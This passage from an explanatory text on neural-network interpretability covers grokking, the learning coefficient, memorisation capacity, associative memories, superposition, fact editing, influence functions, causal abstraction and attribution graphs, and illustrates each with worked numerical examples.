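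A second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. Late in training its λ fell sharply, while many of the weights in its final normalisation step shrank to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so in this case it became less robust as it became simpler.

λ fell during the third stage of the language model too. This is awkward for the theory, whose standard examples have λ rising as the loss falls. Lowering λ at a constant loss would also reduce F, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

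### Attention heads that grow apart

If the random walk moves only one part of a network, it estimates λ for that part alone. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) did this for each attention head in the same kind of language model. The heads' λ curves were similar at first, then separated into groups that matched the heads' functions. Heads with a low λ followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching, while those with a high λ had memorised common token sequences. In the second layer, heads with a higher λ tended to have memorised more sequences.

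Two induction heads had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a clearly higher λ on computer code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They removed each head in turn and found that the model's predictions that depended most on this head involved more punctuation and special characters. This is one of the better results for the theory, because the researchers used λ to make a specific prediction and confirmed it with an intervention. However, they trust only the ranking of λ estimates, not their exact values.

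### Addition on a dial

A stricter test needs a network whose method people already know in detail. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provided one. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then suddenly improves.

Their one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right.

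Nanda and colleagues found that the network had turned addition into rotation. It represents each number a as an angle wa on a dial, by means of the sine and cosine of that angle. It then finds the angle of the sum with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Increasing a or b by 1 changes the angle by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

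The network needs more than one value of k to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones. For 100 + 20 with k = 14 alone, the right answer, 7, scores 1, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If we add the scores for all five values of k, 7 gets 5 and 15 gets only about 1.4.

Interventions on the network support this explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

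Because they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could track how it formed during training. Two of their measures were the loss with only the five frequencies kept and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, both measures showed it switching to rotation, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, while weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised.

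Researchers cannot use these measures to predict a new ability, because calculating them requires knowing the method the network eventually learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says this is typical of such measures. It also describes an alternative to the explanation from singular learning theory. In this alternative, a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. This explanation correctly predicted new effects, including networks that lose their ability to generalise when they train further on less data.

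### What λ adds to the story

Estimating λ does not require knowing the method. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 middle neurons to add modulo 53, using 100 different random starts. Their estimate of λ, made from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed, while accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. They explain that both solutions fit the training data about equally well, so the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy.

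Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not support this ordering as clearly as their measurements do. For these networks, the formulas give a λ of at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising, the reverse of the measured order. The two figures are hard to compare, because the first treats one layer as frozen and the second assumes that every neuron has a distinct function. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions with fewer distinct neurons, but the generalising figure stays within the upper limit for memorising only if no more than about a third of the neurons are distinct.

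The theory also does not explain when grokking happens. In the formula, a switch between solutions comes from an increase in n, the number of training examples, but the training set stays the same size during grokking. The formula also has no separate term for weight decay. Cullen and colleagues accept that the question of which solution is preferable is separate from the question of when training reaches it. Researchers do not agree that grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) mentions a proposal that it is more like the slow relaxation of glass.

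### Which data shaped which part

λ reduces a network, or one part of it, to a single number. Susceptibilities give more detail by connecting a network's behaviour to its training data. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, define a susceptibility as the rate at which an average over nearby weight settings changes when the training data shift slightly. Nobody has to retrain the network to find it, because a theorem from statistical physics equates this rate with a covariance that the random walk can estimate.

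Suppose the walk visits two settings equally often. At the first, the loss on a training example is 0.1 below its average and the loss on a benchmark is 0.4. At the second, the example's loss is 0.1 above its average and the benchmark loss is 0.6. The two losses rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.01, so giving this example more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss.

*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a model with 3 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. About half matched features that another method had found. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

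Researchers can also run the calculation backwards, choosing a change they want in the network and working out how to reweight the data to produce it. They call this patterning. *Patterning* (2026) used it to speed up or delay the formation of induction heads in small models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) then tried it on a reward model with 9 billion weights. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training comparisons, reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model.

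Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the right answer was, so the overall score barely changed. The benefit was large for chat and almost zero for code. Accuracy also fell on requests where the model should have preferred an answer to a refusal, from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easy version of that test. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. The same weights also reduced the bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

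This shows control over a fairly large model, although the target came from the same benchmark that measured the improvement. It is weaker evidence for the theory of λ, because the link between the rate of change and the covariance holds for Bayesian models in general, singular or not.

### Measurements at a billion weights

In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of weights, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Later work suggests that running the method on models that large is easier than getting reliable numbers from it.

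Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B learned to match brackets. They used interventions to identify the components responsible, then measured all 144 of the model's components at 154 points in training. With standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

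Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to settings that preserved the predictions. Changes in the curvature of the loss around a component tracked changes in its effect on the answers, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Curvature is also a standard measure that doesn't require singular learning theory, so the results support a smaller role for λ than its proponents hoped.

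### Bayesian theorems and gradient descent

The most basic objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs all settings at once, and its stages depend on the amount of data. Gradient descent follows a single path, and where it ends up depends on where it started and how long it runs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to ordinary training is a conjecture.

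Proponents reply that gradient descent on small batches is noisy, and that over time it often visits weight settings roughly in proportion to the probability a Bayesian learner would give them. Hoogland and colleagues also cite an experiment on small networks that compress and reconstruct data. Both gradient descent and Bayesian learning jumped between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the jumps. Some proponents add that experiments confirming a general theory justify broader conclusions than isolated findings do. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the theory had predicted the stages in which λ fell.

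Even a perfect measurement of λ would not reveal what a network had learned. Hoogland and colleagues concede that after detecting a change, "it remains to interpret the change". They see λ as a way to notice developments that nobody was looking for, which researchers can then investigate by other means. In the tank network, a jump in λ might have shown when the weather detector formed, but a tank detector could have caused the same jump. To tell the two apart, researchers would have had to find out what the network's activations represented.

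## How language models store facts and features

When a language model answers that Paris is the capital of France, the answer comes from weights that training adjusted to predict text, not from a list of facts that developers gave it to look up. Researchers can now measure fairly well how much information these weights hold, but finding where a model stores a particular fact has proved much harder.

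### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model can often produce a text that it has not memorised. For example, a model that can add can complete a sum that was not in its training data. To measure memorisation alone, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them.

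Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Identifying each token takes 11 bits, or 11 yes-or-no answers, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. To measure how many of these a model has stored, we count the bits someone with access to the model would still need to write the string down, and subtract that from 704. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the model gives every correct token a probability of ½, the string takes 64 bits instead of 704, so the model has stored 640 bits of it.

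Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on increasingly large sets of strings. The models stored small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

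At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta's Llama 3 model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. This estimate assumes that the 3.6-bit figure holds for models 400 times larger than the largest in the experiment.

Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and found that predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training data approached a model's capacity, then improved quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model starts to generalise, storing what its examples have in common, when it can no longer memorise each one separately.

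They also derived a formula for how well a model's loss on a text reveals whether that text was in its training data. For current models, which train on more than 100 tokens per weight, the formula predicts that this test does no better than guessing on an average text. They checked the formula on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. Four of six predictions were within 0.03 of the measured score, where 0.5 means guessing. For the other two, the formula predicted 0.75, and the measured scores were 0.66 and 0.71.

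### Two bits per weight for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity to store facts rather than strings. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender at random, and wrote English biographies of them. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. When models with 1 million to 500 million weights were trained on each fact 1,000 times, their capacity peaked at about 2 bits per weight, and no model exceeded 2.3. With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per weight.

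The figures of 3.6 and 2 probably differ mainly because the two groups counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts, although their models also had to learn English sentences and link a name to its facts in many wordings.

Language cannot be the only factor, though. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the random-data method to small transformers that memorised random labels, with no English involved, and measured 0.785 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. The number of bits per weight therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the network.

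All these experiments also used data chosen to fill the model's memory, so the 3.6 gigabytes are better understood as a model's capacity than as the amount it actually stores. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the amount of useful knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's models fell by a factor of 20, for facts that appeared 100 times in training. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the drop to a factor of 2. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out arbitrary facts, leaving a capacity for them that is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights.

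In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts. They tuned the training settings more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a network could memorise grew exponentially with its width. A network only 19 dimensions wide could store 49,920 facts, using 4,617 weights outside its embedding table, which holds one learned vector for each token.

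But when Basareh and colleagues also counted the roughly 316,000 weights in the embedding table, the six largest sets of facts gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, close to the older figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between facts and weights to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret.

### Two facts in four weights

A table of weights can store facts in much the same way as a Hopfield network stores patterns, except that the cue and the answer are different vectors. Suppose France is (0.6, 0.8), Japan is (0.8, −0.6), Paris is (1, 1) and Tokyo is (1, −1). To store "France → Paris", multiply each entry of Paris by each entry of France. The result is a 2 × 2 table called an outer product. Do the same for Japan and Tokyo, and add the two tables:

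| | France → Paris | Japan → Tokyo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| Second row | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.6 | −0.2, 1.4 |

Multiplying the summed matrix by the vector for France gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 for the first row and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1 for the second. The result, (1, 1), is the vector for Paris. Multiplying the same matrix by the vector for Japan gives (1, −1), the vector for Tokyo. The matrix gives the right capital for both countries, although each of its weights combines numbers from both facts.

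Recall is perfect here because the vectors for France and Japan are perpendicular. When the cue vectors are not perpendicular, the result also contains crosstalk, as in a Hopfield network. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) shows that this crosstalk includes every other stored answer, multiplied by the overlap between that answer's cue and the current one.

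Only two cues can be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so storing a third fact causes interference. Suppose Italy is (1, 0) and Rome is (−1, 1), and we add their outer product to the table. Multiplying the new table by Italy gives (0.4, 0.8). The dot product of this vector with each city is 1.2 for Paris, 0.4 for Rome and −0.4 for Tokyo. Paris scores highest, so the memory returns the wrong city for Italy.

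The table can still store all three facts. With (−1, 2) as its first row and (0, 5) as its second, it gives the right city the highest score for each country. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that training large tables also produces weights that differ from the plain sum. The plain sum raises the scores of all the right answers, but those scores vary widely. The trained weights make each right answer score just above its strongest competitor.

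### How many facts fit

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved exactly where interference defeats every possible table. They assume random vectors with d entries and n facts, each with its own answer. In the plain sum, the right answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer's score is random, with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, where ln is the natural logarithm. The right answer stops winning when this largest score reaches 1, which happens at

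d² = 2n·ln n

This argument is rough, but the proof confirms the formula for the best possible table. Barnfield and colleagues prove success for the plain sum only when d² exceeds 8n·ln n, which requires four times as many weights to store the same facts.

With d = 1,000, the table has a million weights and can store about 46,500 facts according to the formula. Each fact is one of n possible answers, or log₂ n bits, so the table stores 0.72 bits per weight. The formula is exact only as d tends to infinity, and Giorlandino and colleagues found that tables of ordinary size hold more than it predicts. When a table is given more facts than the limit, the right answer can still rank near the top, which might be enough if later layers can narrow down the candidates.

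A transformer also has to find the relevant words in a sentence. Each of its layers has an attention step followed by a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti studied a one-layer transformer that receives a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. They proved that it can answer every question correctly if the number of weights in either the attention step or the MLP grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and that no method can succeed with far fewer weights. In their experiments, networks could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights, and vice versa.

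Nichani and colleagues also followed training in a simplified version of this network. It learned the relation first and the subject later, so for a time it answered a question about France's capital with a random capital. They call this a form of hallucination. These errors stop with further training, so the same process may explain a model's wrong answers about facts that appeared too rarely in its training data.

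Their proofs assume that each token is represented by a fixed random vector. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies networks trained by gradient descent on a limited number of examples and finds that they reach the best possible capacity when the input is short.

In a real model, training also adjusts the token vectors, which can change where the facts are stored. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that in small transformers each subject's vector became the sum of the vectors for its answers, one for each relation. The MLP only selected the answer to the question. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the network answered questions about a new set of facts without retraining, which would be impossible if the MLP stored the old facts.

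### More features than dimensions

A network also represents features, which are properties of its current input, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think that a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition.

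A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. A standard probability bound guarantees that at least 22,000 directions can fit in that space with no two overlapping by more than 0.2. In 2,000 dimensions, the guaranteed number is about 485 million.

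The overlaps cause little error as long as few features are active at once. In 1,000 dimensions, ten active features typically shift the reading of another by about 0.1, while a thousand shift it by about 1, which is as large as the signal itself.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can find such arrangements. Its network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to restore the original:

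h = Wx

y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The smallest example has two features and one hidden dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.7, h is 0.7 and the output is (0.7, 0). If only the second is active, with the same value, h is −0.7 and the output is (0, 0.7). The single dimension represents both features, and the network fails only when both are active. If each is independently active 1% of the time, both are active in one in 10,000 inputs. A network that represented only the first feature would fail whenever the second was active, which is one in 100 inputs.

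When many features were active at once, the trained network gave the most important ones their own perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains how to see this in the table WᵀW. The diagonal entries show how strongly the network reconstructs each feature, and the other entries show the interference between features. In the small example, the interference is −1, and the max(0, ·) step removes it when only one feature is active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) adds that features can overlap even when the network drops some of them, and that whether it represents them all depends on the data and the network's width.

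Superposition makes a network harder to interpret because a single neuron can help represent many unrelated features. Researchers therefore train separate "dictionaries" to isolate the features. The toy model is easier to check than a language model because its designers chose the features.

Computing with features takes many more neurons than representing them. One simple computation is AND, which checks whether two features are both active, as the second middle unit does in the two-switch network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how one layer can compute more ANDs than it has neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it may have room to represent exponentially many.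 The limit for facts in a table of weights has the same form.

### Looking for a fact and changing it

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, that layer should be the best place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

Researchers have used causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, to locate facts in language models. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researchers then run the noisy version again, but copy back the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried the fact.

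An editing method called ROME changes a fact by treating a table of MLP weights as a memory like the one above and adding a single outer product to it. In the two-fact table, adding the outer product of (Rome − Paris) and France changes the answer for France to Rome. The answer for Japan stays the same because the vectors for Japan and France are perpendicular.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and tried to replace each one with a falsehood at nine layers. Meng and colleagues had recommended editing layer 6 because tracing pointed to the early and middle layers on average. But many individual facts seemed to be stored in other layers, and edits at layer 6 worked for those too. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained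 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

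"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so, which would allow an edit in one layer to override information from others. It also concludes that tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact. The experiments covered simple facts in two fairly small models, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

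Work on capacity gives more reasons to doubt that every fact is stored in one particular part of a model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with all their MLPs removed still stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, the facts were stored in the token vectors. Measurements of how much a model can store mostly agree to within a factor of about two when training is thorough, but nobody has a reliable method for finding the weights that hold a given fact in a large model.

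### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Data attribution avoids the question of location by asking which training examples led to an output. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the network and compare the outputs, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in output ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ lists the slopes of the removed example's loss with respect to the weights, H is the table of curvatures of the total loss, and ∇f lists the slopes of the output.

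Suppose the two-switch network trains only v, on two conflicting examples. The output should be 0 when both switches are on and 2 for the input (2, 0). The losses are (2 + v)² and v², and their sum is lowest at v = −1, where the network outputs 1 for both. The second example's ∇ℓ is −2, and H is 4. The formula predicts that removing this example would change v by −0.5 and lower the output from 1 to 0.5. Retraining without it would lower the output to 0.

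The estimate is only half the true change because removing one of two examples also halves the curvature. If the first example appeared 99 times and the second once, the formula would predict a change of −0.0198, and the true change would be −0.02. Language models are trained on so many examples that removing one is usually a small change, which makes the estimate more accurate.

The size of language models is a bigger problem. For a model with 8 billion weights, the curvature matrix H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Large networks have many flat directions, which leave H without an inverse, so researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature. In 2023 Anthropic researchers estimated influences in language models with up to 52 billion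 weights, but they could check their approximation directly only in much smaller networks.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated a related form of attribution, called susceptibilities, for a reward model. Their results passed a stricter test, because a further experiment confirmed which group of training comparisons had lowered the model's accuracy. The influence of a group is easier to verify than that of a single example.

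A reliable attribution method might list the training photographs that made the tank classifier more likely to label a new picture "enemy", but someone would still have to notice that those photographs were all taken in cloudy weather.

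## How a decision is traced through a network

Training data can explain why the tank classifier relies on clouds, but the step from one cloudy photograph to the answer "enemy" happens in the network's activations. To explain an output causally, we identify something in the input or inside the network and describe how the output would have changed if it had been different. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that in one sense we already have such explanations, because anyone can change a number in a network and recompute the output. But we still lack causal explanations that people can understand.

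An explanation of a decision also needs the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson caused the peck, because a scarlet target would have had the same effect. Similarly, an explanation of a network's decision should rarely cite the value of one activation to six decimal places.

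### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction, published in full in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, compares a network with a simple program. It requires matching each variable in the program to a part of the network. The program explains the network if changing a variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The program first computes S = x + y and then adds z. According to the map, certain neurons at a location L carry S.

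To test this, researchers first run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which gives 6. They then run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. Finally, they run the base input again, but overwrite the activations at L with the recorded ones. The same swap in the program changes S from 3 to 9, so the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed one swap test, or "interchange intervention".

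One swap proves little. A location that carried y + z would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A different source input separates the possibilities:

| What L carries | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| all three | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the share in which the network and the program give the same answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the network matched the program in 870,000 of them, the score would be 87%. A wrong program can score above zero by chance. If L carried y + z, the program that starts with x + y would still match the network in 6.7% of the swaps.

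A location can score perfectly on the test for x + y even if it carries 1 and 2 separately for later layers to add, since swapping both numbers also gives 12. To show that the network has already added them, one has to show that x cannot be swapped alone at L.

### How well simple programs fit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A classifier based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older type of recurrent network was right 46% of the time. Swap tests showed that the BERT model partly followed the structure of a step-by-step logical program, but gave no sign that the recurrent network did.

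In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied the three-number task in a real language model. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then tested seven programs at every layer. Three programs kept one number separate, three added a pair first, and one added all three numbers at once.

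Because features are often directions in activation space rather than single neurons, the researchers swapped activations along directions. They used gradient descent to search for the rotation of the space that gave the highest score, and each swap replaced the activations along 256 of the rotated directions.

The researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, every program except the one for the total fitted only partly. Among the programs that first add two of the numbers, the one that computes x + y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to x, but not z, when it processes y. The program for the total scored perfectly at every layer, but that score is almost uninformative, because any location that carries everything relevant to the answer will pass the test.

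Pîslar and colleagues responded by combining programs, so that an explanation can use different programs for different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. At any given level of accuracy, the combinations explained more inputs than single programs did, but explaining more inputs still made the explanations less faithful. This is a modest result for such a simple task, and it suggests that there may be no single, simple program to find in a trained network.

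### Two circuits in one network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. They often look for one by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the answers stay the same. More than one part of the same network can pass this test.

Suppose we add two middle units to the two-switch network, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and add their outputs to y. The network answers "exactly one switch is on" if y is above 0.5. We can now keep only the original pair of units, which counts and cancels, or only the new pair, which takes the difference:

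| Input | Counting pair alone | Difference pair alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On the four ordinary inputs, either pair gets every answer right on its own, so each looks like a complete explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that networks often have more than one such explanation. They studied small networks that compute logical functions, which let them list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Swap tests did not narrow the candidates to one either, because several programs could pass them, and one program could fit several parts of the same network.

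Testing on new inputs helps rule out incomplete explanations. In the table, (2, 0) rules out the counting pair as the whole explanation, because the pair gives "no" where the network gives "yes". The difference pair fails at (2, 1). The network uses both pairs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about two inputs that are always equal. A program can count as a valid abstraction on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and still make a wrong prediction for (1, 0).

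Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network does and both allow people to change it, either may be good enough. That is reasonable for many purposes, but an overlooked circuit can matter when someone tries to control the network. If an engineer found only the counting pair and removed it to stop the network from recognising a single switch, the network's answers on ordinary inputs would stay the same.

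### Maps that fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any program fits any network.

One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Suppose a layer in the adding network produces 3.002 for the input (1, 2, 3), where the 3 is x + y and the final 2 is a trace of y that later layers ignore. A complex enough map can use such traces to identify the input. After a swap, it can set the activations to whatever values make the rest of the network output the answer that the program requires. The map then performs the program's computation, and the network only provides activations that identify each input and a way to produce each output.

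Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models that had random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Untrained models cannot do this task, but the researchers found maps under which the models scored 100% on swap tests for a program that does it.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, as Pîslar and colleagues did by allowing only rotations. A rotation can turn the activations but can't assign a convenient value to each input separately. However, this assumes that networks store information along straight directions. If a network stores something along a curve, a rotation may miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

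One check, based on their experiment, is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything that training produced. Researchers can also fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, since a map that only memorised its examples would fail on the new ones.

### A dictionary for activations

Swap tests check a program that somebody has already thought of. Nobody has a list of candidate programs for a model that writes poems and answers questions, so researchers at Anthropic start by identifying features and then work out how these features affect each other.

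Because of superposition, one neuron usually helps represent many features. A sparse dictionary converts the neurons' activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose two neurons represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and have activations (−1, 1.73). The dictionary takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and sets the negative results to zero. This leaves only the second feature, with a strength of 2, and multiplying its direction by 2 restores the original activations.

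If the first two features both have a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives each of them a strength of only 0.5. A dictionary therefore works best when few features are active together.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what a transformer's MLP blocks do rather than just describing activations. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one. Training minimises the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. One for a small 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active.

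### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced the MLPs with the features. For the 18-layer model, the modified version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

Because a copy that matches the original model half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, the researchers corrected it for each prompt. They added the part of each MLP's output that the copy missed as an "error node" and reused the original's attention pattern (which tokens each token attends to, and how strongly). The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but possibly by a different mechanism.

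With attention fixed, the effects of the features on each other add up. If one feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a second feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the second feature's input. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as arrows, which lead from the tokens of the prompt to the output.

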